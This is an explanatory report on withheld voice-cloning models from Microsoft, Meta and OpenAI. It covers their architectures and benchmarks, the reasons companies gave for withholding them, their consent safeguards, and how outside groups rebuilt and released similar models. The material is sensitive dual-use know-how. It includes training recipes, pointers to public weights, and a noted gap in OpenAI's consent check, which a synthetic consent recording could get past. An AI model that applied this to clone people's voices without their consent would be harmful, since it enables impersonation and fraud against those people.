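# Withheld voice-cloning models: VALL-E, Voicebox and OpenAI's Voice Engine

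## January to June 2023: Microsoft and Meta announce VALL-E and Voicebox without releasing them

Voice cloning means generating new speech that sounds like a particular real person. Most cloning systems are text-to-speech systems. The user supplies a sentence and a recording of the person (the reference sample), and the system returns audio of that voice speaking the sentence. For years this required clean studio recordings and often extra training for each new voice. A zero-shot text-to-speech model requires neither and can imitate a voice that was not in its training data from one short recording.

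In January 2023 Microsoft announced VALL-E, a zero-shot model that clones a voice from 3 seconds of speech. In June Meta announced Voicebox, which can do this from 2 seconds. Neither company released its model or offered the public a way to use it.

Voice cloning was already publicly available before VALL-E. YourTTS, an earlier zero-shot model by Casanova and colleagues, was free to download. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which introduced VALL-E, used the released YourTTS checkpoint (a file of trained weights) as a baseline. Microsoft and then Meta therefore withheld an improvement in quality over what anyone could already download.

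A developer can share a voice-cloning model in one or more of three ways. It can publish a paper describing the method, release the code and weights (the learned numbers that make up the trained model), or offer hosted access, where the model stays on the developer's servers and users send in text and recordings. A paper helps only people with the skill, data and hardware to rebuild the model. Anyone with a suitable computer can run released weights, and no one can recall them. With hosted access, the developer decides who can use the model and for how long. Withholding a model means announcing it without releasing its weights or offering public access. Microsoft and Meta both did this, though they published their methods in detail.

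### VALL-E: speech as a language model's text

VALL-E uses the design of text models such as GPT-3, which predict the next token in a sequence. Raw audio fits that design badly because it has tens of thousands of samples a second, each of which can take any of 65,536 values. Wang and colleagues therefore put a neural audio codec in front of the model. This network compresses sound into a sequence of discrete codes and turns the codes back into sound.

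They used an existing, pretrained codec called EnCodec. It converts audio at 24,000 samples a second into 75 frames a second, with eight codes for each frame. Each code comes from a table of 1,024 entries. A 3-second reference recording, which has 72,000 samples as raw audio, becomes 225 × 8 = 1,800 codes. The first code gives a rough version of the frame, and each later code corrects part of the remaining error. The early codes hold most of the information about broad properties such as the speaker's identity, and the later ones hold most of the fine acoustic detail.

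VALL-E splits its own work along the same line, between two networks. A sequential network predicts the first code of every frame, one frame after another, as a text model predicts words. A parallel network then fills in the other seven codes, taking all frames at once and one code level at a time. Write x for the text as a string of phonemes (speech sounds), P for the codes of the reference sample, P₁ for the first-level codes in it, and c₁ to c₈ for the eight code sequences of the new speech, which together make up C. The model's probability for the new speech is then

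p(C | x, P) = p(c₁ | x, P₁) × p(c₂ | c₁, x, P) × … × p(c₈ | c₁, …, c₇, x, P)

In words, the probability of the whole block of codes is the probability of the first-level sequence given the text and the sample, times the probability of each further level given all the levels before it. The opening factor breaks up again over time, because the sequential network works frame by frame:

p(c₁ | x, P₁) = ∏ₜ p(c₁(t) | c₁(1), …, c₁(t−1), x, P₁)

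The model is split this way because the length of the new clip depends on how fast the person speaks and is unknown at the start. A network that works frame by frame can determine the length as it goes. Once the length is fixed, the remaining seven levels need only one pass each.

To clone a voice, the user gives VALL-E the reference sample, its transcript and the new sentence. The system joins the two texts and treats the sample's codes as the start of the output. The sequential network continues from those codes in the same voice. It draws each code at random from its predicted probabilities, so two runs on the same sentence differ in pace and emphasis. EnCodec's decoder turns the finished codes into sound. The speech also keeps the sample's emotion and room acoustics, such as anger or an echo.

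VALL-E copies a speaker's voice mainly from the reference sample given to its sequential network. When Wang and colleagues removed the sample from that network but left it in the parallel one, the error rate did not change, but the speaker similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236. That score comes from a speaker-recognition model and runs from −1 to 1, with higher values meaning the voices are more alike.

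Microsoft trained VALL-E on LibriLight, 60,000 hours of English audiobook recordings by about 7,000 speakers. Earlier systems had used 600 hours at most. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team trained a speech recogniser on 960 hours of labelled speech and used it to generate them, which introduced some errors. Training ran for 800,000 steps on 16 NVIDIA V100 GPUs, the equivalent of two ordinary eight-GPU servers. That is very little for a company of Microsoft's size, and a well-equipped university group could match it.

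The team ran its main test on 2.2 hours of LibriSpeech, another audiobook collection, using speakers absent from the training data. The word error rate, the share of words a speech recogniser got wrong, was 5.9% for VALL-E, 7.7% for YourTTS and 2.2% for real recordings. Speaker similarity was 0.580 for VALL-E, 0.337 for YourTTS and 0.754 for two real clips of the same person.

Listeners heard one sentence from each of 40 speakers. Six native speakers rated likeness to the target on a scale from 1 to 5 and gave VALL-E 4.38, YourTTS 3.45 and real speech 4.5. Twelve compared naturalness side by side on a scale from −3 to 3, and put VALL-E 0.12 points above YourTTS and real speech 0.17 above VALL-E. Both panels were small. VALL-E did less well on likeness outside audiobook English. On VCTK, a set of speakers with varied accents, it scored 3.81, YourTTS 3.70 and real speech 4.29, though YourTTS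 had trained on most of those speakers. Wang and colleagues blame the training data's thin coverage of accents. They also report that VALL-E sometimes slurs, skips or repeats words.

### Voicebox: filling a gap in a recording

Five months later, Le, Vyas and colleagues at Meta (2023) took a different approach in *Voicebox*, training a model to restore missing parts of recordings. They blanked out a stretch of each recording, usually 70 to 100% of it, and the model had to reconstruct it from the surrounding audio and the full transcript. To clone a voice, the user places a reference sample next to an empty stretch and supplies the text for both, and the model fills the stretch with matching speech. The same method can replace a few words in the middle of a genuine recording, which VALL-E cannot do properly because it only continues from what came before.

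Voicebox represents sound as a spectrogram rather than as discrete codes, with 100 frames a second and 80 numbers per frame. A small duration model first predicts how long each phoneme should last. The main network, which has 330 million parameters, then turns random noise into a spectrogram step by step. It is trained by flow matching, in which a network learns the direction that moves noise towards real data at each step. A separate network, called a vocoder, then converts the spectrogram into a waveform.

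For each training example, take a real spectrogram x₁ and a block of pure noise x₀ of the same size, and draw a straight line between them. At time t, running from 0 to 1, the point on the line is

xₜ = (1 − t) x₀ + t x₁

and the direction of travel is x₁ − x₀, the same at every moment. (Le and colleagues keep a tiny extra constant in both expressions, which changes nothing here.) The network v sees the halfway-noisy point xₜ, the time, the surrounding audio a and the text z, and has to name the direction. The loss is its squared error, averaged over random recordings, noise, times and holes:

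L = E ‖ m ⊙ ( (x₁ − x₀) − v(xₜ, t, a, z) ) ‖²

The mask m is 1 inside the hole and 0 outside, so only the missing part counts.

To generate speech, the system starts from fresh noise, gets a direction from the network, moves a little way along it, and repeats until t reaches 1. Long steps go off course on a curved path because the direction keeps changing, but on a straight path a long step lands close to where many short ones would. The real path is not perfectly straight, since the network has learned an average over many possible recordings, so the system needs a handful of steps rather than one. In a scaled-down experiment, Le and colleagues compared the straight path with the curved one that diffusion models use. With four evaluations of the network, the word error rate was 2.4% for the straight path and 11.5% for the curved one. With eight, it was 2.2% and 3.0%. Going from eight evaluations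 to 32 barely improved intelligibility, though similarity still rose from 0.481 to 0.508.

On the LibriSpeech test that Wang and colleagues had devised, the full model beat VALL-E clearly.

| | Word error rate | Similarity to the sample after its own compression or vocoding | Similarity to the original sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real speech | 2.2% | – | 0.754 |
| YourTTS | 7.7% | – | 0.337 |
| VALL-E | 5.9% | 0.580 | – |
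| Voicebox | 1.9% | 0.681 | 0.662 |

The two similarity columns need careful reading. Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E's output with a reference sample that the codec had compressed and restored, so both recordings contained the codec's distortions. Le and colleagues argue for comparing with the original sample. In a variant of the test where the model continues a sentence, that change lowers VALL-E's score from 0.508 to 0.452, still below Voicebox's 0.593. Voicebox's error rate may be lower than that of real speech only because its output is easier for the recogniser to transcribe, not because it is clearer than a human voice. Le and colleagues warn against reading the error rate as a measure of quality. Listeners still rated real recordings higher for likeness, at 4.01 out of 5, against 3.71 for Voicebox and 3.19 for YourTTS.

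The claim that Voicebox was "up to 20 times faster" than VALL-E holds for one setting. With two evaluations of the network, Voicebox made 10 seconds of audio in about 0.31 seconds, against 6.2 for VALL-E. The default is 32 evaluations, and at 64 Voicebox was 4% slower than VALL-E. Generation takes twice as long with an optional technique that strengthens the influence of the text and the sample. Voicebox set its speed and accuracy records in different configurations.

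Le and colleagues left VALL-E out of their listening tests because, they write, "the model is not available". They got its score of 0.452 from its authors by private communication. To time it, they built their own version, which took 6.2 seconds compared with the original's 10. Timing requires only the architecture, not trained weights, so this was not yet a working copy, but it shows how much a competent team could build from the paper alone.

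Voicebox's training method was just as open. Le and colleagues trained an English model on 60,000 hours of audiobooks and a multilingual one on 50,000 hours in English, French, German, Spanish, Polish and Portuguese, with English making up over 90%. The multilingual model can reproduce a speaker's voice in another language. Across the languages that YourTTS also covers, its average error rate was 5.2%, compared with 10.9% for YourTTS. Training the English model took 500,000 updates, each on about 40 minutes of audio, or between five and six passes through the data. The vocoder, a modified version of the published HiFi-GAN, took 7.5 days to train on 8 GPUs. The audiobooks were in the public domain, and the alignment tool and the equation solver were public software. Neither company relied on secret voice data, and outsiders later built open models based on both methods.

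### The reasons each company gave

In the last paragraph of their paper, under "Broader impacts", Wang and colleagues write that VALL-E "may carry potential risks in misuse of the model". The two risks they name are fooling systems that identify people by voice and impersonating a specific speaker. They suggest that someone could build a detector for VALL-E's output to address these risks, and they promise to apply Microsoft's AI principles in further work. They do not write that Microsoft is withholding the model. Microsoft's catalogue entry for *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, which dates the paper to January 5, 2023, has links to the text and demos but no information about release.

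Some reporters suggested reasons for the missing code. AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* said that it "could be because" of the impersonation risk. TechRadar's *Microsoft has a new text-to-speech AI tool to wow and annoy us* cited Benj Edwards of Ars Technica on the missing code and took its absence as a sign that the risks were still under consideration. Futurism's *Talk to Me* went further, saying Microsoft had explained that it was holding the code back because of "potential risks in misuse of the model". The quotation is genuine, but it comes from the "Broader impacts" paragraph, where it does not concern a decision about code. At the end of the month, Curry (2023), in *Microsoft Previews Audio Cloning AI System*, was more cautious, saying that the public could not try VALL-E and that Microsoft had not confirmed whether they ever would be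 able to.

Microsoft's demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, gives more detail, but it is poor evidence of the company's position in January 2023, because Microsoft's records date the page to June 2023 and show edits as late as May 2025. The page is for "research demonstration purposes only". Its ethics statement explains that the experiments assumed the speaker's agreement, and that any real-world version should include a way for speakers to approve the use of their voice and a detector for synthesized speech. This sets conditions for deployment but does not rule it out. Only Microsoft's page for the successor, VALL-E 2, explicitly states that the company had "no plans" to open access to the public. Concern about misuse may well have been why Microsoft did not release VALL-E in January 2023, but company laboratories also commonly publish papers without code, and nothing Microsoft published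 at the time shows which was the reason.

Meta, by contrast, said explicitly in its research announcement of June 16, *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), that it was withholding both the model and the code "at this time" because of "the potential risks of misuse". It described the choice as a balance between openness and responsibility, shared audio samples and the paper, and hoped other researchers would build on the work. Those aims are in some tension, since a researcher who builds on the paper ends up with what Meta held back. The announcement for the general public, also titled *Introducing Voicebox* (2023), describes virtual assistants and friends' messages read aloud in their own voices, but doesn't mention the risk of misuse or the decision to withhold the model.

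Meta's research announcement also mentioned a "highly effective classifier" that distinguishes real speech from Voicebox's. Le and colleagues describe it in an appendix to the conference version of their paper. It is a small convolutional network that scores a window of the clip every quarter second and averages the scores. They tested it on clips in which Voicebox had regenerated 30%, 50% or 90% of the speech, and it made no errors in distinguishing these from untouched recordings.

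The detector probably got that perfect score by picking up traces of the vocoder rather than the forgery, since the same kind of classifier separates untouched recordings just as easily from real speech that has only been passed through the vocoder. Le and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, with the real clips also put through the vocoder. Accuracy fell to 90.7% for clips that were 90% synthetic, 80.9% at 50%, and 70.4% at 30%, where guessing would give 50%. At 30%, the detector missed about a third of the doctored clips and, by the same figures, raised a false alarm on roughly a quarter of the real ones. It is therefore weakest on real recordings with some of the words changed. All of the clips were audiobook speech, and all of the fakes came from Voicebox itself, which the public did not have. The tests do not show how the detector would do on a copy of Voicebox built by someone else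 with another vocoder.

Meta could have released Voicebox under a non-commercial research licence, as it had done with its LLaMA large language models four months earlier, in February 2023. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasted the Voicebox decision with that release and with chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's commitment to open-source AI. Such a licence would have given speech researchers the model's weights while withholding them, at least formally, from everyone else. Meta did not explain why it ruled this out. It may have reasoned that a cloned voice harms an identifiable person in a way that a paragraph of generated text usually does not, but it cited only the risk of misuse.

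## 2024 to 2026: VALL-E 2, Voice Engine and the move to restricted access

Microsoft and Meta published their methods but did not release their models. OpenAI, by contrast, has described Voice Engine, which clones a voice from 15 seconds of speech, only in outline, but it put the model into ChatGPT in September 2023. The public could use it there only with voices that OpenAI had chosen. OpenAI publicly previewed the cloning six months later.

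### Voice Engine, 2022 to 2024

OpenAI built the first version of Voice Engine in late 2022, shortly before Microsoft announced VALL-E. OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research*, posted on June 7, 2024, gives the fullest account of what followed. Staff tried the prototype on a mix of public and private voice samples, and OpenAI says it did not use the results to train the models in its products. From summer 2023, the company showed policymakers what the technology could do and discussed the risks with them.

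In May 2023 OpenAI began casting professional voice actors, with help from talent agencies and casting directors. In September it launched ChatGPT's voice mode, which used Voice Engine to speak in the chosen actors' voices. In November it added text-to-speech with six preset voices to its API, which lets other companies' software use models on OpenAI's servers. Late that year it let a small group of partners copy voices they chose themselves. OpenAI disclosed these private tests to the public on March 29, 2024, in *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024).

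The June post explains roughly how the model works. OpenAI trained Voice Engine on recordings paired with transcripts to predict the sounds a speaker would most probably make for a given text, across many voices, accents and styles. To generate speech, the system starts from random noise and uses the 15-second sample and the new text to remove the noise step by step, until the result is close to how that speaker would say the sentence. This diffusion process is related to the flow matching in Voicebox. OpenAI does no extra training for a new speaker, so the sample alone determines the voice. The company calls the model small but gives no parameter count, training data or benchmark scores, so the post's few paragraphs would be little help to a team trying to rebuild it.

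The programmer Willison (2024), who had built a tool on the API, was surprised to learn that OpenAI had made each of the six preset voices from a 15-second recording of an actor. The presets were therefore clones themselves. Developers who sent text to the API used the same model as partners who uploaded recordings, but OpenAI supplied the voice samples for the developers.

OpenAI gave the risk of misuse as its reason for not releasing Voice Engine widely. It wrote that speech resembling real people's voices carries "serious risks, which are especially top of mind in an election year". Fortune (2024) reported the announcement alongside an investigation in New Hampshire, where thousands of voters had received robocalls imitating President Joe Biden's voice just before the presidential primary. OpenAI said it would decide "whether and how" to deploy the technology at scale after the tests and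 a public discussion. It also urged other institutions to prepare, for instance by no longer relying on voice to identify bank customers.

The partners' projects show which uses OpenAI thought were worth the risk. Age of Learning, an education company, used Voice Engine for scripted voice-overs and for spoken replies to pupils. HeyGen, which makes video avatars for businesses, translated people's speech into other languages in their own voices. The accent carried over too, so a French speaker's sample produced English with a French accent. Dimagi gave community health workers spoken feedback in Swahili and in Sheng, a mixed language popular in Kenya, and Livox offered voices to people who cannot speak. At the Norman Prince Neurosciences Institute in Rhode Island, doctors restored the voice of a young patient who had lost her fluent speech to a brain tumour. Their sample came from a video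 she had recorded for a school project, which would not have been enough for a system that needed an hour of studio recording.

These partners agreed not to impersonate anyone without consent or legal right, to get the original speaker's explicit and informed consent, and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. They also agreed not to build features that let individual users create their own voices. OpenAI watermarked the audio to trace clips back to Voice Engine and monitored how partners used the model. Most of these rules bind only people who have signed an agreement. They are workable for a handful of known organisations but much harder to enforce on thousands of anonymous customers.

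OpenAI therefore wanted two further safeguards for any broad release, whether its own or anyone else's. A service should verify that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and it should keep a "no-go voice list" that blocks voices too similar to those of prominent figures, such as politicians and celebrities. Private people would not be on the list, so they would depend entirely on the consent check.

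### VALL-E 2 and "human parity"

Microsoft researchers published a successor to VALL-E in the same month as OpenAI's technical post. *VALL-E 2* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made two changes to the sequential network, which predicts the first code of every frame.

The first VALL-E's random draws from the full range of codes made its output unstable. A common remedy, nucleus sampling, draws only from the most probable codes, those that together account for a set share of the probability. If that share is small, however, the model can get stuck in a loop and emit the same sound indefinitely. VALL-E 2 uses "repetition aware sampling". The system draws a candidate code by nucleus sampling and then calculates

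r = (number of the last K codes identical to the candidate) / K

If r exceeds a threshold, the system discards the candidate and draws again from the full range of codes. Chen and colleagues set K to 10 and the threshold to 0.1. The check takes almost no time, and it lets the system stick to the most likely codes without getting stuck in a loop.

The other change, "grouped code modelling", makes the sequence shorter. The network predicts G neighbouring codes in one step, so with gₛ for the s-th group the earlier frame-by-frame product becomes

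p(c₁ | x, P₁) = ∏ₛ p(gₛ | g₁, …, gₛ₋₁, x, P₁)

Generating ten seconds of speech takes 750 steps at one frame per step and 375 at two. On LibriSpeech, processing frames in pairs left the word error rate unchanged at 1.5%. Groups of eight raised it to 4.2% and made the voice less like the speaker's.

Neither change needed more hardware. Chen and colleagues trained on 16 V100 GPUs, as the VALL-E team had. They used 50,000 hours of transcribed audiobooks and a codec and decoder that anyone could download. They found that 10,000 hours gave almost the same results on LibriSpeech, which makes the work easier to copy on a small budget.

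The paper's main claim is that VALL-E 2 is the first zero-shot model to achieve "human parity". Microsoft's project page defines this as scoring better than real recordings on word error rate and on listener ratings of naturalness and likeness to the reference sample. Twenty native speakers of American English gave the ratings, using sentences from 40 LibriSpeech speakers and 60 VCTK speakers. The table shows results for the version without grouping. Its error rates and automatic similarity scores are for a single attempt at each sentence.

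| | Word error rate | Likeness, rated 1 to 5 | Naturalness against real speech, −3 to 3 | Automatic speaker similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech, real speech | 1.6% | 4.13 | 0 | 0.779 |
| LibriSpeech, VALL-E 2 | 1.5% | 4.61 | +0.033 | 0.643 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample, real speech | 0.3% | 4.47 | 0 | 0.623 |
| VCTK, 3-second sample, VALL-E 2 | 0.9% | 4.42 | +0.207 | 0.447 |
| VCTK, 10-second sample, real speech | 0.3% | 4.74 | 0 | 0.709 |
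| VCTK, 10-second sample, VALL-E 2 | 3.3% | 3.95 | +0.117 | 0.558 |

On LibriSpeech the model passes all three comparisons, two of them narrowly. It could score higher than real speech on likeness because listeners compared each clip with one particular recording. The model imitates the sample it has, whereas a real reader sounds different from one passage to the next. The original VALL-E, which Chen and colleagues retrained for the comparison, also scored higher than real speech on likeness, at 4.45.

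On VCTK, with its varied accents, the claim does not hold by Microsoft's own definition. The best likeness rating, 4.47, only equals that of real speech, and it comes from the version that predicts codes in pairs, using the shortest sample. With 10 seconds of speech, listeners had more to compare, and the model fell well below real speech. Generating each sentence five times and keeping the best attempt brings the error rate with a 3-second sample to zero, but the best attempt is chosen using the error rate itself, and the real recordings had no equivalent selection. The automatic similarity score, which is not part of the definition, is below that of real speech in every case. Part of that gap comes from the codec, since real LibriSpeech recordings drop to 0.715 when they pass through it.

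So the "human parity" claim is based on a small panel's ratings of short clips of read English. This is still worrying, because a fraudulent phone call can be short and the listener has no recording to compare it with.

Chen and colleagues state that VALL-E 2 is "purely a research project" and that Microsoft has no plans to put it into a product or expand public access, which the VALL-E paper had not said. They list the same dangers as the VALL-E paper did but do not give them as the reason for the decision. The headline of Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* attributes to scientists the claim that the model is "too dangerous to release". The article supports this with the sentences about having no plans and about the risks, but these are separate in the original, and the link between them is the reporter's own reasonable inference.

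### From Voice Engine to Custom Voices

OpenAI's position hardly changed over the next year. The Decoder's *OpenAI releases new AI voice models with customizable speaking styles* reported that developers using the speech models released in March 2025 could tell a voice to talk like a pirate, for example, but could not create or copy a voice. OpenAI said it planned to allow custom voices later. In May, BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025) found that Voice Engine was still limited to a short list of partners, who were by then working on speech therapy, customer support and video game characters, among other things.

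OpenAI later released the ability to copy a chosen voice through newer models, under conditions, and never opened Voice Engine itself for that purpose. On December 22, 2025, *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced "broader access to Custom Voices" for OpenAI's business customers. Salama describes cloning as a way to give a company's support agent or avatar a "unique brand voice", and writes that the latest models copy the sample more faithfully. The feature is limited to "eligible customers", who must go through OpenAI's sales staff. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) repeated that arrangement for GPT-Live-1, a model that can listen and speak at the same time.

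To create a voice, a customer must upload two recordings, according to OpenAI's current developer guide. In one, the speaker reads a set sentence declaring that they own the voice and consent to OpenAI making a synthetic model of it. The guide supplies the sentence in 16 languages, and the process fails if the speaker departs from the wording. The other recording is a reference sample of at most 60 seconds, which the system rejects if the speaker does not match the one in the consent recording. An organisation can create up to 20 voices.

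This is the consent check that OpenAI called for in March 2024. It stops a customer from cloning a stranger's voice by uploading only a podcast recording. It would be less effective against someone with another cloning tool, who could generate the consent sentence in the victim's voice. The guide does not describe any test that the recording is live. The sales process is the stronger barrier because it gives OpenAI a known customer to hold responsible. The guide does not mention a no-go list.

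Any API customer can now create a voice without a recording by describing its accent, age, pitch and texture. OpenAI forbids children's voices and requests to imitate a named person or a fictional character. A description such as "warm, mid-range, slightly raspy" fits many people, so this feature carries far less risk of impersonation than cloning from a recording, and its looser terms make sense.

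ChatGPT users still cannot clone a voice. According to CMOtech, ChatGPT's voice mode has a fixed set of voices and safeguards against imitating real people. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) states that supported audio from the model has carried a SynthID watermark since July 31, 2026, and that anyone can check for it with a public verification tool.

OpenAI is probably retiring Voice Engine. It plans to shut down the text-to-speech models tts-1 and tts-1-hd on January 6, 2027. Its retirement schedule does not label them Voice Engine, but they appear to be the models behind the preset voices of November 2023. In *OpenAI silences familiar voices*, Snell (2026) describes using one for an audio newsletter because, unlike most newer models, it read the text without dropping or inventing words. Snell moved to ElevenLabs, which also sells voice cloning.

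### Microsoft's and Meta's own cloning products

Microsoft's statement that it had no plans for VALL-E 2 applied only to that model. Seven months earlier, in November 2023, the company had announced "personal voice", a feature of its Azure cloud service that copies a speaker's voice from about a minute of audio. Customers have to apply for access, the speaker has to record a statement of consent, and Microsoft watermarks the output. OpenAI later adopted very similar terms.

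Meta announced Audiobox, the successor to Voicebox, at the end of November 2023 and offered the model to selected researchers. A public demonstration let visitors copy their own voices, but they first had to read aloud a prompt that changed quickly, which made it hard to use an old recording of somebody else. OpenAI's fixed sentence lacks that protection. In August 2025 Meta gave creators on Facebook and Instagram access to a tool that dubs their videos between English and Spanish in an imitation of their own voice. The tool translates what the speaker has already said, so it is of little use for making someone appear to say something new.

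### Why OpenAI delayed

OpenAI had come close to selling voice cloning in 2024. BGR, citing TechCrunch, writes that the company planned to add it to the API on March 7, already under the name Custom Voices. OpenAI had set prices and intended to offer it first to 100 developers, chosen for apps with a "social benefit" or for "innovative and responsible" uses. It did not launch the feature that day, and three weeks later it published the preview with no way to sign up.

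OpenAI says it held back Voice Engine out of caution. Speech Technology's *OpenAI Holds Off on Voice Cloning Tech for Now* accepts this explanation, describing a company that was ready to launch and pulled back as fears of misuse grew. However, OpenAI already knew about the January robocalls in New Hampshire and the coming election when it was preparing to launch in March 2024, and it has not said what changed. Its later conduct is better evidence of caution. OpenAI kept the restrictions long after the election, and when it widened access, it required the consent check it had asked for. BGR's guess that the company wanted to avoid controversy in an election year may explain the postponement, but it does not explain why the restrictions continued into 2025.

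Fear of regulation would have been another reason to delay. OpenAI had been showing the technology to policymakers since the previous summer, and it justified the preview partly by its "voluntary commitments", presumably the safety pledges that it and other developers made to the White House in July 2023. After that, a scandal over a candidate's cloned voice would have been awkward. But this evidence is circumstantial, and no public document links the delay to a particular rule or warning.

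A commercial motive explains OpenAI's decision to withhold Voice Engine in March 2024 less well than it explains what came after. Fortune pointed out that start-ups were already selling voice cloning, so OpenAI was giving up revenue in an existing market. It had also applied to trademark the name Voice Engine just over a week before the preview, after the planned launch date, which suggests that it still expected to sell something. In May 2024 it presented GPT-4o, a model that handles speech directly. The Decoder believes this replaced Voice Engine, which would explain why the older model never reached the wider market. Selling Custom Voices through account managers is equally consistent with seeking large corporate customers and with caution.

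Publicity may have been the main reason OpenAI announced a model it was not releasing, but it does not explain why the company called off a launch that would have brought both publicity and paying customers. GZERO Media's *That robot sounds just like you* called the announcement "less like a product launch and more like a warning shot", and OpenAI said in June that the preview was meant to raise awareness of synthetic voices. Such a warning also advertises the company, and the trademark application is as consistent with a publicity motive as with a commercial one.

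## 2023 to 2026: how outsiders rebuilt the capability

OpenAI published too little about Voice Engine for anyone to copy it, but VALL-E and Voicebox were easier to reproduce. Wang and colleagues published VALL-E's training objective, layer sizes, batch size and learning rate. Anyone could download the EnCodec codec and the LibriLight audiobooks. The speech recogniser and speaker-recognition model that scored the results were also available, so an outsider could check a copy against the original's numbers. Le and colleagues chose public scoring models for Voicebox to make such comparisons easier.

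Replicators still had to train their own weights, which took hardware and a lot of trial and error. In *VALL-E Revisited*, Bozik, Verberne and Borekens (2024) describe what the VALL-E paper left them to work out. They struggled to tell whether their model was learning, because the usual measure counts a correct code that arrives one frame late as a mistake. They devised a more tolerant measure, which gave a different picture of progress. The parallel network became unstable when they trained it in mixed precision, which saves memory by storing some numbers less exactly. The output was also unintelligible unless they calculated the mask, which controls which parts of the input the network can use, the same way during generation as during training.

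Data was less of an obstacle. Bozik and colleagues used 221 hours of clean speech in two languages, under 0.4% of what Microsoft had used, and describe the results as high-quality. They published audio samples but no error rate or similarity score, so their results are hard to compare with Microsoft's.

### Copies of VALL-E

On January 11, 2023, six days after the date of Microsoft's paper, a programmer known as enhuiz (2023) created a code repository called *VALL-E*. It contained code for both networks and for training them, though enhuiz may have added some of this later, since the updates continued until May. It never included a trained model. The one worked example had memorised a single recording, and enhuiz warned that it was "not usable".

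A second programmer, lifeiteng (2023), followed on January 27 and got further, training a demonstration model on a single graphics card with LibriTTS, a collection of 585 hours of audiobooks. Microsoft's team had taken each 3-second training sample from "the same utterance", which could mean several things, so lifeiteng programmed several versions and recommended one that differs from the paper's. Like Microsoft, lifeiteng published the method but withheld the well-trained models, quoting the company's warning about impersonation and explaining that the decision was "to avoid abuse".

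On August 14, 2023, a team called Plachtaa (2023) released trained weights for a copy of VALL-E X, Microsoft's multilingual version of VALL-E. Plachtaa had relied on lifeiteng's training code and saw no need to publish its own version, which was nearly the same. The model speaks English, Chinese and Japanese, copies a voice from 3 to 10 seconds of speech, and fits on almost any NVIDIA graphics card. It may not have been the first of its kind. Plachtaa credits Bark, an earlier open model that also predicts EnCodec codes, but lists easy voice cloning as an advantage of its own model over Bark.

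Plachtaa's release page has no benchmark scores, and early copies trained on small datasets were probably much worse than the original. *Codec Does Matter* (2024) reports results for a VALL-E trained on LibriTTS with public code. In the test where the model continues a real sentence, its word error rate was 7.7%, twice the 3.8% Microsoft reported. Its voice similarity score was 0.41, against the 0.452 Meta's team obtained for the original. Replacing the codec with one that also captures the content of speech cut the error rate to 3.3%, without as much training speech as Microsoft used, but left voice similarity unchanged.

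Amphion, an open-source project led from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, did train at Microsoft's scale with its second version of VALL-E. Its first weights, *valle_libritts*, were released on December 12, 2023, and were trained on the same small audiobook set. For the second version, Amphion rewrote the model around the design of Meta's Llama language models, replaced EnCodec with another public codec, and trained on 45,000 hours of audio. *Amphion* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023; updated September 2024) reports an error rate of 3.4% and a similarity of 0.51 for this model, compared with 3.8% and 0.51 for Microsoft's.

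The match is less exact than it looks. Amphion's test clips lasted 10 to 20 seconds, while Microsoft's lasted 4 to 10. Microsoft also got its 0.51 by comparing VALL-E's output with a codec-processed sample. If Amphion used the original recording, as its name for the measure implies, the fairer figure for VALL-E is 0.452, and Amphion's copy may have imitated voices better than Microsoft's model did.

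### From Voicebox to F5-TTS

Researchers at the same university and several other Chinese institutions rebuilt Voicebox for *Emilia*, published in July 2024. They trained it on four A100 GPUs, using 44,500 hours of English audiobooks. On LibriSpeech, its similarity score was 0.625, not far below Meta's 0.662, but its error rate was 6.1%, compared with 1.9% for Meta's. They built it to compare training data, so they may not have tried very hard to match Meta's scores.

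Their main contribution was Emilia, a dataset of 101,654 hours of speech in six languages from podcasts and video sites. Unlike the audiobooks that Microsoft and Meta had used, Emilia is mostly spontaneous speech, with pauses, repetitions and changes of speed. When the team trained the Voicebox copy on Emilia's English portion instead of audiobooks, similarity on conversational test clips rose from 0.528 to 0.601, though both scores on LibriSpeech got worse.

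The team also published the software that turns raw recordings into training data. It removes background music, separates the speakers, transcribes each segment and discards poor audio. One server with eight consumer graphics cards processed about 600 hours of recordings in four hours and kept 29% of the audio. At that rate, it could produce a dataset of Emilia's size in a little over three months. Replicators already had enough speech from public audiobooks to start with, and the software let them make training data from almost any kind of recorded speech.

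Chen, Niu and colleagues (2024) trained F5-TTS, a descendant of Voicebox, on about 95,000 hours of English and Chinese speech from Emilia, and released the code and weights that October. The model has 336 million parameters, about as many as Voicebox. Training took over a week on eight A100 GPUs, or at least 1,344 GPU-hours.

F5-TTS keeps Voicebox's flow matching and gap-filling task but drops the separate duration model. It estimates the length of the new speech from the number of characters in the text, then pads the text with filler symbols until it is as long as the audio. The network itself matches the text to the sound. E2 TTS, an earlier model, introduced this simplification. When Chen, Niu and colleagues rebuilt E2 TTS at a small scale, it got more than half of the text wrong in 7% of Mandarin test clips, and generating those clips again did not help. They fixed this mainly by passing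 the text through a small separate network before combining it with the sound. In small models trained on the same data, the error rate was 4.2% with their design and 9.6% with E2 TTS.

They also changed how the system moves from noise to speech. Voicebox can divide the path from t = 0 to t = 1 into equal steps. F5-TTS takes evenly spaced values u and converts them with

t = u + s (cos(πu/2) − 1 + u)

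The default setting is s = −1, which reduces this to t = 1 − cos(πu/2). Halfway through the steps, at u = 0.5, t is 0.29, so the system takes half its steps in the first 29% of the path. This early part largely determines which words the model says, and the later steps fill in detail. To check this, Chen, Niu and colleagues mixed a little of the reference sample into the starting noise and asked for a different sentence. With equally spaced steps the model repeated the sample's words, but with the new spacing it said the requested sentence. The change works on other flow-matching models without retraining, so it could also improve existing copies of Voicebox.

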